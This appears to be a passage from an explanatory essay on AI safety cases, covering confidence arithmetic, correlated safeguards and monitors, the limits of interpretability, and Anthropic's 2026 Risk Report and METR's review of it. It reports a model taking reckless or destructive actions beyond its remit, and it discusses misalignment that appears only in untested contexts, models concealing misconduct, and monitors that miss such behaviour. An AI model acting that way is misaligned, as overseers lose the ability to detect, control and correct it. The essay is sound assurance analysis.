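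Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a systematic way to judge such an argument. Assessors check that the logic is valid, weigh the evidence, search for defeaters and examine the remaining risks. They may also express their confidence in the top claim as a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a published template for arguing that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with cyberattacks.

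Confidence in a safety claim is easy to confuse with a probability inside the claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster, who may predict sunshine and also know that such predictions are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather. Similarly, a 99% success rate does not mean that assessors should be 99% confident in a safety claim. If the tests were independent and representative, 100 failures in 10,000 would make assessors almost certain that the failure rate is below 2%, but would also refute the claim that the ablation never fails.

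Developers can justify more confidence in a safety claim by making the claim weaker. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated limit. When an intervention is known to miss some inputs, often only the weaker kind of claim is defensible.

Confidence also shrinks as an argument gets longer. If the top claim needs n components to be true, and the assessors have confidence cᵢ in component i, there are two simple ways to combine them:

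sum of doubts: confidence = 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

product: confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The product assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues applied both formulas to a seven-component fragment of the cyber case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. Adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%, and multiplying the seven confidences gives about 95.2%. With 95% confidence in each component, adding the doubts leaves 65% confidence in the whole, and multiplying the confidences gives 70%.

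The chatbot's argument has several such components, including that the grader is accurate, the conversations are representative, and the ablation does not cause a new problem. Few of them warrant 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow for a complete safety case, although several different arguments for the same claim could help. They found trustworthy numbers hard to get, but trying to produce them improved the case.

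They also suggest that developers decide which defeaters to investigate first by considering how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to survive investigation, and how much work the investigation would take. For the chatbot, the cluster of failures in other languages comes first because it is large and easy to study. The 12 scattered failures barely change the success rate, but they could reveal a second cause of agreement, which would break the argument that the ablation removes the cause. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company join the search with the explicit aim of finding flaws in the case, because developers tend to overlook weaknesses in their own systems.

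### What the intervention is for

Researchers can use an intervention as evidence about a mechanism even if it misses a large share of inputs. Jalal-Kamali's ablation, for example, showed that a direction mattered even though a third of the original clarifying questions remained. Such exceptions limit how much of the behaviour the direction can explain, but they count less against the explanation if researchers can predict them.

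A safeguard is different, because people are exposed to its failures whether or not anyone understands them. The tolerable residue depends on how many failures reach users:

expected failures = uses × (share in which the behaviour would occur) × (share of those that the safeguard misses)

If a system is used a million times a day, a behaviour would occur in one use in 1,000, and a safeguard misses 1% of those cases, about 10 failures a day get through. That may be acceptable for a rude reply but not for advice that could kill someone. The calculation assumes that nobody is looking for inputs the safeguard misses. If someone is, developers should plan for the most harmful exception an attacker could find and use repeatedly.

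A safety case cannot prove that a behavior is absent if the intervention fails to remove it on even one input. If tests find no such input, the case still needs a sound coverage argument or a proof for the untested inputs.

Developers can make mistakes when they use evidence gathered for one purpose to support a different claim. In a safety case for AI, they commonly argue that a model is unable to cause some harm, that controls prevent it from doing so, or that it can be trusted not to. An ablation that runs in the finished product is a control, so its 99% success rate supports the second argument. A developer who cites the same figure to show that the model is unable to misbehave needs more evidence. So does a developer who steers a model not to notice tests, sees no misbehaviour, and concludes that the model has no hidden tendency to misbehave.

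### How much a second safeguard adds

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. If two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, together they miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

The correct formula without the assumption of independence is

share missed by both = (share missed by the first) × (share of those that the second also misses)

If the second safeguard also misses half of the harmful requests that the first one misses, 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, get past both. Out of a million harmful requests, that is 5,000 instead of the 100 expected if the misses were independent. The second safeguard then only halves the number of failures, although it catches 99% of requests when tested alone.

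Two safeguards can fail on the same requests even when neither affects the other. Suppose 10% of requests are hard to classify, perhaps because they are ambiguous, and each safeguard misses a random tenth of the hard requests and none of the easy ones. Each misses 1% of all requests. On average, they both miss the same 1% of hard requests, which is 0.1% of all requests, or ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption that separately written aircraft programs fail independently, and the same caution applies to safeguards.

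The second safeguard's value therefore depends on how often it catches the first one's exceptions, which developers can measure directly. If the first safeguard failed on 100 of 10,000 test requests, they can run the second on those 100. Even if it catches them all, by the rule of three it could still miss up to 3% of such cases, for a joint failure rate of up to about 0.03%. Supporting the figure of 0.01% would take about 300 exceptions without a miss, and therefore about 30,000 tests of the first safeguard.

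A list of exceptions can also help the company design a second safeguard. If the health chatbot's ablation fails mostly in languages other than English, the company can build a second safeguard that works especially well in those languages. The two safeguards can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, at least on the kinds of exception the company has already found.

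### Two safeguards on the same direction

Suppose a developer ablates a direction and also installs a monitor that raises an alarm when an activation extends too far along it. Both safeguards assume that the behaviour always involves this direction, so they are not independent layers.

In the earlier toy example, a behaviour occurs whenever x + y is more than 2. Suppose the developer ablates x and sets the monitor to raise an alarm when x is above 2. Input A, at (3, 0.5), sets off the alarm, but the ablation already stops the behaviour there. Input B, at (1, 2.5), still produces the behaviour after the ablation and doesn't set off the alarm, so the monitor misses the same input the ablation misses. The monitor also has to read the activation before the ablation, because afterwards x is zero for every input and the alarm can never go off.

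Choosing a second direction at right angles to the first does not guarantee independence either. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one such direction could weaken another in later layers. Two directions computed from the same prompts may also both work badly on the kinds of input those prompts left out. For example, if none of the prompts were in Spanish, both directions may work badly in Spanish.

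A separate program that reads only the chatbot's answers is less likely to fail on the same inputs as the ablation, because it does not depend on how the chatbot represents agreement. But it may also be worse in Spanish, so the developer still has to test it on the inputs the ablation misses.

### Can interpretability provide assurance?

People disagree about how much developers should expect from looking inside a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability that researchers need to understand models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would probably reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Even if Anthropic achieves this, interpretability could miss some problems, including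 serious ones.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deception in advanced models, because the tools are imperfect and failing to find signs of deception does not show that there is none. He didn't think behavioural tests alone would be reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one layer among several. By the arithmetic above, its value depends on whether it catches what the other layers miss. It could add a lot if it can detect deception in a model that behaves well in every test, but very little if the model hides its deception from both interpretability tools and behavioural tests.

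Nanda's team later proposed pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers judge their tools by performance on measurable safety-related tasks, called proxy tasks, rather than trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The team's examples included steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to notice tests. This approach suits safeguards because they need a known and acceptable failure rate more than a full explanation. But a tool can keep improving on a proxy task after the task has stopped reflecting the real goal. The team advised researchers to look for flaws in their own proxies but gave no clear test for when a proxy has stopped working, though a set of unexplained exceptions could be an early sign.

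Barez and colleagues describe a gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. This is a reason for a safety case to record unexplained exceptions, even when there are few.

Feakins and colleagues, engineers who work on safety in other industries, argue more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but too little of the method. Most AI safety cases try to justify a finished model just before release, whereas an aircraft's safety comes from careful decisions throughout its design as well as from successful test flights. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template from the cyber example for supporting a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument that connects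 the two.

By this standard, the health chatbot's safety case begins too late. The company should also have asked why training produced a chatbot that agrees with false beliefs, and whether different training would have prevented it. After release, it should keep collecting exceptions and revise the case when they affect its conclusions. Without this work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision already made. Some AI researchers reject safety cases for a similar reason and would rather developers focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

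The people who approve a release may not understand even a well-argued document, especially if they are in a hurry or an AI system wrote it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, therefore want developers to assess understanding separately. One document, the Understanding Basis, would show that the argument is coherent and rests on evidence, that its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision, and that it either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why not.

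Whether a simplification is accurate enough depends on the decision it supports. The claim that one direction controls a behaviour may be accurate enough to justify a safeguard backed by an effective second layer, but far too inaccurate to prove that the behaviour is absent.

The people making the decision would show in a second document that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand, including the chatbot's 12 unexplained failures, and say whether it matters. A good way to test their predictions would be to show them new conversations and ask where the ablation will fail.

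Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found that justifying their understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as document them. But no decision-maker has yet taken the tests they devised, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from fluent repetition.

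### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The largest published argument of this kind from an AI developer covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. In the part on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, Anthropic considers whether a model with access to an organisation's systems could use them to cause catastrophic harm later, such as by sabotaging safety research or planting flaws in future models. In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the August report, Anthropic expresses less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than it did in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

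Anthropic's argument separates pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only on particular ones. Context-dependent misalignment resembles the inputs an intervention misses, since most tests would look fine and the danger would lie in the rest. Anthropic claims that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but for the context-dependent kind it claims only that the expected harm is low.

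A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the second claim has to be weaker. Suppose each kind of misalignment has a 10% chance of being present before testing, and the tests would catch 90% of pervasive cases but only 30% of context-dependent ones. If the tests find nothing, the chance of pervasive misalignment falls to about 1%, while the chance of context-dependent misalignment falls only to about 7%. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, discusses a similar step in the April assessment, where Anthropic argued that its tests would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. The strength of that inference depends on how well the tests detect the kind of misalignment in question.

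Anthropic supports its claim about context-dependent misalignment partly with weaker versions of its arguments about pervasive misalignment. It also argues that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, which current models probably cannot do. Finally, it argues that monitoring would probably prevent the harm, because a misaligned model would likely make several attempts, many of them in settings Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic would probably detect at least one and respond in time.

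Repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But the chances may not be independent, which is also the weakness in the arithmetic of two safeguards. If there is a one-in-five chance that the monitors cannot recognise this type of behaviour at all, the overall chance of detection can't exceed 80%, however many attempts the model makes. The monitors' designers are also most likely to have overlooked behaviour that occurs only in unusual contexts.

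Evidence from inside the models has a supporting role. None of the eight main claims is about the result of an intervention. The claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely rests on experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave, an analysis of the training process, and the alignment assessment, a broad set of tests of how the model behaves. Interpretability contributes mainly through the alignment assessment. In its February report, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" alongside tests of sabotage ability and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.

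Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5 found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. Such internal evidence is useful for understanding misconduct that testers have already seen, but much less useful for misconduct that appears only in contexts nobody has tested. A direction linked to deception may stay inactive throughout a test because the model is honest, or because the test never included the situation that would activate it. Steering a model not to notice tests removes one possible reason for it to behave well, but does not reveal which other situations would trigger misconduct.

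Anthropic acknowledges this by listing as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also acknowledges that models may be better at concealing misconduct than it believes. That would undermine much of the argument, which often treats the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that there is none. In the terms of the chatbot example, Anthropic treats these doubts as remaining risk. It estimates that risk by judgement, whereas the chatbot company could count failures.

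Outsiders have begun to challenge the argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers with this access can find gaps in the reasoning and defeaters that the developer left out. To find new exceptions, they would also need to run their own tests on the models.
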